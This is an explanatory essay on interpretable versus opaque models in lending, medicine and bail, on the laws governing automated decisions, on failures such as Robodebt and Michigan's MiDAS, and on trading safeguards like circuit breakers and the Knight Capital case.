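The "simple" model in these tests used only five variables. In a separate comparison without regulation, an ordinary linear model reached an AUC of 0.860 against 0.867 for XGBoost, so most of the accuracy lost by the five-variable model came from dropping variables rather than from giving up boosted trees. The findings held when Blattner and colleagues allowed ten or twenty variables, but they did not test a binned scorecard or an additive model, which would have better represented what a bank could build. They note that a regulator could in principle combine the two options, for instance by imposing her constraint on a fairly simple model.

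The assumption about knowledge is more demanding, because the regulator has to know the data and her own ideal model to specify the right coefficients. In the tests, the researchers calculated that ideal with XGBoost on the same 518 variables. A regulator who could do this for every lender would have little need for the lenders' own models. A real regulator would have to work with a rough estimate, and the theory doesn't quantify how much errors in that estimate would worsen the results.

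Squared error, like the AUC, does not depend on where a lender sets its cutoff. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions, and their approval figures support this at one cutoff.

Finally, the theory assumes that the lender uses its freedom only to make accurate predictions, not to get round the constraint. A lender that profited from the disparity could comply with the five coefficients and restore the gap through the other 513 variables. The description is harder to fake than a SHAP explanation if the regulator calculates it from real borrowers' scores, but she has to obtain those scores herself.

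When the concern is a gap in approvals between groups, the regulator could measure the gap directly and limit it, using the same data on group membership that she needs to build the targeted description. Descriptions are more useful for harms that haven't happened yet, such as losses in a recession. Waiting for such losses and then fining the lender would be slow, and Blattner and colleagues point out that a regulator who relies on fines can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck.

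### The case for accuracy in medicine

Some philosophers and doctors think it is wrong to give up accuracy for understanding. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this view before arguing against it. The view's best-known advocate, the philosopher Alex John London, calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that offset the risk to patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Patients accept this because they care more about whether a treatment works than why. Defenders of opaque models add that people are opaque too, since a doctor's explanation of her own diagnosis may be a story she made up afterwards.

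Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate prediction doesn't help a patient until a doctor acts on it properly. In research on "algorithm aversion", experts often reject a system's advice even when it has a good record, especially if they find the system opaque. Some pathologists want a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they then judge themselves. For them, knowing why the system picked an area may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

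Suppose doctors alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. An opaque system gets 92% right, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable one gets 88% right, and doctors follow it 90% of the time. If their decisions to follow a system have nothing to do with whether it is right, the opaque system leads to 86% correct diagnoses and the readable one to 87.2%. If doctors followed the opaque system 70% of the time, it would lead to 88.4%, more than the readable one.

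The reply therefore depends on how doctors behave, which could change with training or experience. It refutes the claim that the more accurate model is always better for patients, but it doesn't show that readable models are usually better. The comparison with aspirin suggests that trials could settle the matter. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand if trials show that patients who take it do better. Hospitals could likewise compare patients' health, and not just diagnostic accuracy, under the two kinds of system. Hatherley and colleagues noted that there was little evidence of this kind even for the most accurate medical systems.

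London's argument applies only partly to lending and bail. A patient and her doctor both want her to recover, so she loses little by not knowing how the system works. A borrower and a bank have partly opposed interests, and a defendant may need to contest a score used to keep him in jail. An explanation is valuable to the borrower and the defendant even if it doesn't improve decisions on average.

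### What the law requires

The main European and American rules on automated decisions don't require simple models. They mostly regulate whether a human takes part in the decision and what the affected person can find out about it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

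The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both provisions in cases about credit scores. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever an outside score implies.

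The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

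The court suggested that a company might comply by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company can do this with an opaque model by running it again on the altered data. A SHAP contribution would not be a reliable substitute. In the earlier example, the contribution was 19 points, but altering the data changed the result by 28.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to have human oversight and to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A developer can use a complex model and supply tools for interpreting it.

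The EU has since postponed the act's main duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted on 8 July that took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the court's rulings, which rest on the GDPR.

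In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific main reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. This comes closer than the European rules to limiting the model itself. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons don't fit the case.

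On this reading, a lender may use boosted trees if it can accurately identify what counted against each applicant. It is harder to say whether SHAP is accurate enough, because its attributions depend on the reference group each applicant is compared with. A scorecard isn't required, but it makes compliance much easier.

The CFPB withdrew many guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and the regulation. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July, changed three subjects in the regulation, none of which is notices of refusal. The amendment does affect the kind of regulation that Blattner and colleagues had in mind. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that it eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal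 results, even without intent to discriminate. Regulation B therefore no longer gives a regulator grounds to demand a smaller approval gap for its own sake.

American bank supervisors have also loosened their guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaces guidance from 2011. It lists complexity among the factors that make a model riskier and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models. A bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when evaluating its theoretical construction is impractical. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

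At the same time, one of the other agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three supervisors would ask for information on how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

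## Whether people catch the errors of simple systems

The case for readable models depends on people noticing when a model makes a mistake. A law that makes a bank explain its refusals similarly depends on the applicant, or someone at the bank, noticing when the explanation is wrong. Anyone can check a scorecard's arithmetic in a minute, but many people won't, and those who find a mistake may have no power to correct it. Users of simple systems can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

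### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't change them to fit the results. Participants used a statistical model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

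Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Everyone with a model also saw the same predicted price for nearly every apartment. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some participants had a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, while others had one that used all eight facts. Half of them could see the formula and half saw only its result. Both models added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

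In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, far more than they could plausibly be worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

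Participants who saw the two-factor formula guessed the model's predictions best, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than participants with the opaque eight-factor model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

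More surprisingly, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the formula correct large mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical American homes | Yes |
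| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before mentioning the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned half of them that an apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the formula had too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because the warning helped people correct the model and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. In the first two experiments, people also did worst on several measures when they could see the eight-factor formula, which had the most numbers to read. The researchers noticed that pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence.

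The model misled people even when they couldn't see the formula. In the first two experiments, a comparison group that priced the apartments without a model did worse than the other groups on ordinary apartments but better on the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the third experiment, telling people that the advice came from a human expert made no difference, so the problem may be that people tend to stay close to any number they are given.

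Seeing the formula didn't help people correct a large mistake in any of the four experiments, which is evidence against assuming that professionals will catch errors merely because the formula is on the screen. But the participants were members of the public who received $1 to $2.50 however well they did, and the test of large mistakes used only three unusual apartments. A loan officer has more practice and more to lose. The experiments therefore don't show that readable models make professionals worse at their jobs.

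The formula did help the researchers, who could see from the $350,000 it added per bathroom that the model would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms. They chose their test cases accordingly. A readable model is therefore most useful to someone whose job is to look for its weaknesses. Someone who handles one case after another may need other help, such as an automatic alert for unusual combinations or a rule that they record their own estimate first.

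### What judges do with a score

Judges have more experience and responsibility than online volunteers, and many receive simple scores. Studies have found little sign that judges accept these scores blindly. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in 2011 and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges often overrode the default. Releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky's reform with one in Virginia, conclude that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

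Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. The state had told judges explicitly that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to a summary of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). Incarceration did not fall overall. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety either.

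*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that the judges systematically departed from the score by being lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises a defendant's risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may agree with the score's prediction and still think a long sentence would be wrong. Such an override reflects a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing and doesn't show that the judge caught an error.

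The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well judges supervise a score. Suppose a score makes the right recommendation in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a judge who can't tell which recommendations are wrong overrides 200 of them. On average, the judge corrects 60 mistakes and replaces 140 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, so accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Most of the bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* would not have met that threshold.

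Randomised trials can show what a score adds to a judge's own assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the PSA, the nine-factor checklist. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues' analysis of the trial, found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A judge who largely ignores a score avoids repeating its errors but also doesn't benefit from it. There was tentative evidence that seeing the score made the judge's decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

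*Triage Score* (2026) uses a new trial in Utah to compare three arrangements: the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. It accounts for what would have happened under a different decision. Detaining someone, for example, brings no benefit if that person would have returned to court anyway. To estimate those outcomes, the researchers compare similar defendants whom judges treated differently. They have all the information the judges had, which makes this comparison more convincing than one based only on court records. The three-way comparison is the right one for a court deciding how much authority to leave with the judge, because a trial that only adds or removes the score can't show how the score would perform alone.

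### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule that anyone could work out on paper. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits because they had under-reported their income. The Department of Human Services had records of the income people reported each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total their employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year.

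The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if they couldn't disprove it.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on unemployment benefit. She correctly reports earning nothing in those fortnights. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year but not the date she stopped work, so the system averages her income to $1,000 for every fortnight.

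The size of her debt depends on the income test for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) gives the rates for a single person without children. The full benefit was $538.80 a fortnight. The first $104 of income had no effect, each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. With an assumed income of $1,000, the reduction is

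0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = $522.60

The system calculates that she was entitled to only $16.20 a fortnight and that she owes $6,793.80 over 13 fortnights, although she actually owes nothing. In its early form, the scheme would also have automatically added a 10% recovery fee if she hadn't responded.

The figures in her records and the arithmetic are all correct, but the error is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that this assumption was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

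### How the department moved the burden of proof

The department was already comparing its records with tax data long before Robodebt. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, because each investigation took time. Under the new system, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

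Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for payroll records, which the department had the legal power to obtain. Recipients instead had to find the evidence themselves, for jobs as far back as 2010. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and some of the employers had closed.

The department's early letters also made the error hard to spot. In them, the department asked people to "confirm" their income without giving the compliance helpline number or explaining that the system might average that income. One casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed the tax office's total because it was the correct figure for the year. He couldn't check the assumption behind averaging it because nobody had told him the system would do so. The result was a debt of $3,777.43, which fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment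 and supplied more details.

Glenn lists five people, including Mr S, whose debts were reduced. The department had demanded a total of $16,211 from them, which fell to $1,210 on review. People with bad experiences are more likely to complain, so these cases don't show how wrong the typical debt was. The department didn't know either, because it had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low.

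Evidence in the Federal Court of Australia case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) showed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Many people told the court about hardship and severe distress, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money he didn't owe.

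### People who did catch the error

Several people recognised the problem early, some before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

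By late 2016, recipients and journalists were publicly criticising the scheme, and the department paused it in January 2017 to improve it. Whiteford also warned about averaging that year. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he could hardly believe the government had done it.

The Ombudsman then had a chance to stop the scheme. Glenn's report criticised the letters, the helpline and the treatment of vulnerable people, and recommended a full evaluation before any expansion. But it also concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held when it made each decision. This missed the main problem, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown the debts were wrong. The scheme resumed, and two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was pleased with the department's "significant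 progress" on the recommendations.

The Ombudsman did not have all the facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It referred neither official for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence, and it cleared the four other people it investigated. These findings go further than those of the Federal Court, which said in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw but found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

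Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running. Recipients who appealed successfully could have their own debts cancelled, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging didn't comply with the law.

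In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that Robodebt had been flawed from the outset, did not follow the Social Security Act's method of calculating income and frequently produced inaccurate results. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

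### The cost of correcting it late

The government agreed to cancel the unlawful debts and refund what it had collected. It also paid $112 million, including legal costs, under a settlement the court approved in 2021. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new information. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

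SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, an average of $3,800 each. Services Australia expects those who chose a fixed payment to receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who asked for an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

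SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. The settlements come to about $660 million, so most of the total seems to be money that the government was never owed.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS, a much larger computer system for unemployment insurance, failed in a similar way. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could find people guilty of benefit fraud without any employee looking at the case. It sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did, and it treated failure to answer a questionnaire in time as fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit.

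A later state review found that 85% of MiDAS's 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part. The employees may not account for the whole difference, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but they still missed many errors. Robodebt took money back from people who had mostly done nothing wrong. MiDAS also labelled such people as frauds, which made a reliable check before the decision even more important.

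### What makes an error catchable

In both Australia and Michigan, the institution that made the mistake also stood to collect the money. Its staff could stop the system but had little incentive to look for false debts. Recipients had a strong incentive to look, but each could dispute only her own debt. The Australian class action was unusual because the law firm Gordon Legal had both an incentive to challenge the debts, since it would earn a fee only if it won, and the power to do so for everyone affected. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data alone.

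An institution can give someone this motive and power before anything goes wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also called for better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. Publishing the rule would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because an outside expert could have found the flaw in minutes. An auditor that depends on the department for information can still be misled, as the Ombudsman was, so the commission also called for a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

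People affected by a decision need to be told how the system reached it, but this has limited value if they can't act on the information. Suppose 80% of the people with false debts receive the letter, half of those realise that averaging caused the debt, and half of those can still find their payslips. Only 20% will get the debt corrected. A perfectly clear letter would raise this to 40%. To correct many more debts, the department would have to obtain the payroll records itself, as it used to.

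People also need time to check for errors before the harm occurs. The department could have paused before launching the scheme and had its staff, who already knew how to investigate a discrepancy properly, check 500 averaged debts in the old way. If 40% of the debts were too high, a random sample of that size would have shown this to within about four percentage points. The 500 checks would have equalled 2.5% of a normal year's investigations. In 2017 Glenn recommended testing a sizeable sample, but by then the department had already sent debt notices to more than 100,000 people.

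A pause is also possible in individual cases. The royal commission recommended that the agency should generally not start or continue collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. That would not protect people who never respond, so the department would need to confirm their debts with an employer before collecting. The government would collect some real debts later and might never collect a few, but it can usually wait a few months for $6,793.80 more easily than the woman in the example, who probably can't afford to pay it and wait years for a refund.

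## Automatic halts in securities trading

A trading firm may have only seconds to respond when its software goes wrong, whereas the Australian welfare department could have paused for months to check the debts it was claiming. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital accumulated unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, and its staff took 45 minutes to stop the trading.

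Regulators and exchanges mostly deal with this danger by limiting speed. A firm may use as complex and opaque a trading model as it likes, but its orders must pass automatic checks, a share price can move only so far within a few minutes, and trading stops across the whole market if it falls far enough. These rules combine the action limits described in delegation theory with pauses that give people and other machines time to react.

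### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the fall together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

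Investors were nervous about Greek government debt that day, and there were already few offers to buy. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The group used an algorithm that aimed only to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

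This target created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, although no new buyers had arrived. Something similar happened that afternoon, when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

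| Time (p.m.) | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrink to less than 1% of their morning level |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
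| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |

The same fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time. This time the sale took 20 minutes. A simple cap on the number of contracts sold per minute would have broken the feedback loop.

A safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, triggered the five-second pause. According to CME Group, the price rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in the three minutes after trading resumed. CME had an interest in taking credit for this, and a single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. But the fall ended at the pause, even though the algorithm still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell. The pause seems to have worked by letting buyers return. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider, so the first buyers to return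 were probably other algorithms.

It is still uncertain how much of the crash the fund group caused. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, but other traders' reactions clearly mattered too.

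A second crisis started in individual shares just as the futures market began to recover. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move. Each pause was prudent, since staff needed to check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was carrying. But so many firms paused or withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. A few traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

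Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A halt that protects one firm can therefore make the market more dangerous for everyone else. This supports having the exchange stop all trading in a share at the same time.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight's failure began with old code in SMARS, the software that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

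In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working check for when to stop.

Customers had placed 212 small orders. Power Peg turned them into over 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million shares for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

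Staff had several chances to catch the error. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up. The screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

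Knight lacked an automatic control at the last point before orders reached the market, which could have compared the shares leaving SMARS with the shares customers had ordered. A more readable model would not have saved the firm, because Power Peg was already a simple program. Knight was also losing its own money, so unlike the Australian welfare department, it had a motive to look for mistakes.

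Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but the limit couldn't block orders. If it had been able to, it could have stopped trading within about a second. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the system in about 40 seconds, if the positions grew steadily. The loss would have been around $7 million if it had grown in proportion to the positions.

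The firm's other safeguards didn't cover this failure. One control rejected orders priced too far from the current market, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders and wouldn't have caught an excessive number of trades at normal prices. One trading group's strategies shut down automatically after large losses, but SMARS had no equivalent. Test data left in another system had cost Knight almost $7.5 million the previous October, and the firm had fixed that system without considering whether similar errors could happen elsewhere.

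### Checks before an order reaches the market

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, in SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those whose customers send orders through them. A broker needs controls designed to block two kinds of order:

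- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule, much less than the error had cost.

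The case shows that a firm can believe it complies with such a rule and still be unprotected. Knight's staff had listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule lets each broker choose thresholds that suit its business, so the protection depends on how well the broker anticipates its own failures. A tight threshold catches errors sooner but also blocks sound orders on unusually busy days.

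Many firms and exchanges also have a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones. Since 2018, European Union rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one. Someone has to decide to use it, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A kill switch also leaves existing positions in place. If Knight had disconnected SMARS after ten minutes, it would still have had to close roughly $1.5 billion in unwanted positions. Deciding whether to stop the software is harder when it is partway through offsetting a risk, because stopping it may leave the firm more exposed than letting it finish.

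An automatic trigger suits failures that are easy to define, such as buying more shares than the customer ordered. Staff can keep the manual switch for unclear cases.

### Price bands for individual shares

Price bands catch some errors that get past a broker's own controls. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges first introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses began only after the price had moved, whereas the limit up–limit down (LULD) plan that replaced them, approved by the SEC in 2012, uses bands to prevent trades at prices too far from recent ones.

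The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the calculation:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for large companies' shares and some exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most others. The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less.

Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $50 and can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $47.50, the stock enters a limit state. Trading pauses for five minutes on every exchange unless, within 15 seconds, buyers take the shares on offer or the sellers cancel their offers.

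The bands follow the market, but a new reference price takes effect only if it differs from the old one by at least 1%. If the five-minute average slips to $49.60, the bands stay where they are, but if it falls to $49.40, they move to $46.93 and $51.87. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands' percentage width doubles for large companies.

Because the reference price keeps moving, the bands limit how quickly a share can fall but not how far. A share that loses half a percent every minute never gets 5% below its recent average, so it can drop from $50 to about $37 in an hour without a pause. This is deliberate, since bad news may justify a large fall, but it also allows a faulty program to do considerable damage if it trades slowly enough.

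American shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 pauses followed, so most limit states ended within the 15 seconds. Pauses averaged about 43 per trading day, and their total was 22% higher than in 2024. The exchanges concluded that the bands need no adjustment and made no substantive changes to the plan in 2025. Their report consists mainly of event counts, which can't show whether prices after a pause were more accurate than they would have been without one.

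### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. During the Flash Crash the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the market didn't reach it. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and switched to the broader S&P 500. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the present rules. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, they work like this:

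| Fall from yesterday's close | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Halt of at least 15 minutes, if reached between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another halt of at least 15 minutes, during the same hours |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. If the index falls to 5,580 at 10:00 a.m., rises to 5,700 after trading resumes and then drops to 5,500, trading continues, and the next halt comes at 5,220. A 7% or 13% fall after 3:25 p.m. causes no halt because the market is about to close.

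The decline that triggers a halt is measured afresh each day. In April 2025, the S&P 500 lost about 10.5% in the two days after President Trump's tariff announcement, but trading never stopped because neither day's fall reached 7%. These halts are meant for sudden panics and don't address a decline spread over a week.

Trading in many shares resumes with an auction. The exchange collects orders to buy and sell, then looks for one price that matches as many as possible. Buyers who would have missed a fast-moving price can take part in the auction, which makes the halt more useful than disconnecting everyone for 15 minutes. If an electronic auction at NYSE Arca, one of the NYSE's exchanges, can't find a price within its permitted range, the exchange widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

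### New limits for overnight trading

The biggest recent change is overnight trading. American exchanges planned to begin it on 6 December 2026, mainly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8% of all trading between April and June. With so few buyers and sellers, one large order can move a price a long way.

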